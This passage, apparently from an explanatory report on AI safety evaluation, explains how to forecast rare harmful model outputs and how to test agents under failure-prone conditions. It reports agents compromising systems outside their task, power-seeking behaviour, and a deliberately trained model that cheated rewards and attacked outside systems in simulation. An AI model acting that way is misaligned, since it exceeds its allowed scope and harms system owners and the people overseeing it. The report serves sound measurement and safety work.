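The paper reports that the highest scores follow a regular pattern, so researchers can extend a straight line from a small test to a much larger number of prompts. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad response, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The tenfold increase in prompts raised the highest score, ψ, by about 0.41. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the riskiest of a million prompts will have about a 1 in 15 chance, even though the small test would almost certainly have produced no bad responses.

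Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry and taking power-seeking actions. Their forecasts held across up to three orders of magnitude, such as from 1,000 prompts to a million. The method works only for behaviours that someone has already defined, and the test prompts must resemble real ones. Agents are harder to forecast because the outcome also depends on software other than the model. A forecast based on separate prompts would not have predicted a message board that drew in 1,200 agents.

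Developers can also test agents under conditions that make failures more likely. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22 percent) that no model had solved. These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If a one-in-a-million failure were concentrated in the same way, a developer who tested only unsolved tasks would need about 710,000 runs, instead of 3 million, for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. The developer would then have to adjust the measured failure rate for how rare such tasks are in real use.

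Both companies later used known failures to design such tests. OpenAI built new evaluations from its long-running model's misbehaviour, and reports that improving the model's results on them also made it safer in use. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed training environments that had rewarded cheating or could have done so. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems to complete its task, while the company's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows how such behaviour can arise, but it does not measure how often it will.

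Failure rates in tests can also differ greatly from those in customer use. In preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task. If a failure occurs in 1 percent of laboratory runs, testers have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once in 300 runs. If the rate is 100 times lower in customer use, they would need 30,000 customer runs for the same chance.

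ZDR makes forecasting harder because the provider can't collect real prompts to test. In principle, it could calculate *p* for a few known bad outputs while a sample of live prompts is in memory, then keep only the numbers. That would take extra computation, but it would let the provider forecast from customers' actual requests without storing them. The provider could forecast only failures it had already defined, such as a command to delete a whole disk.
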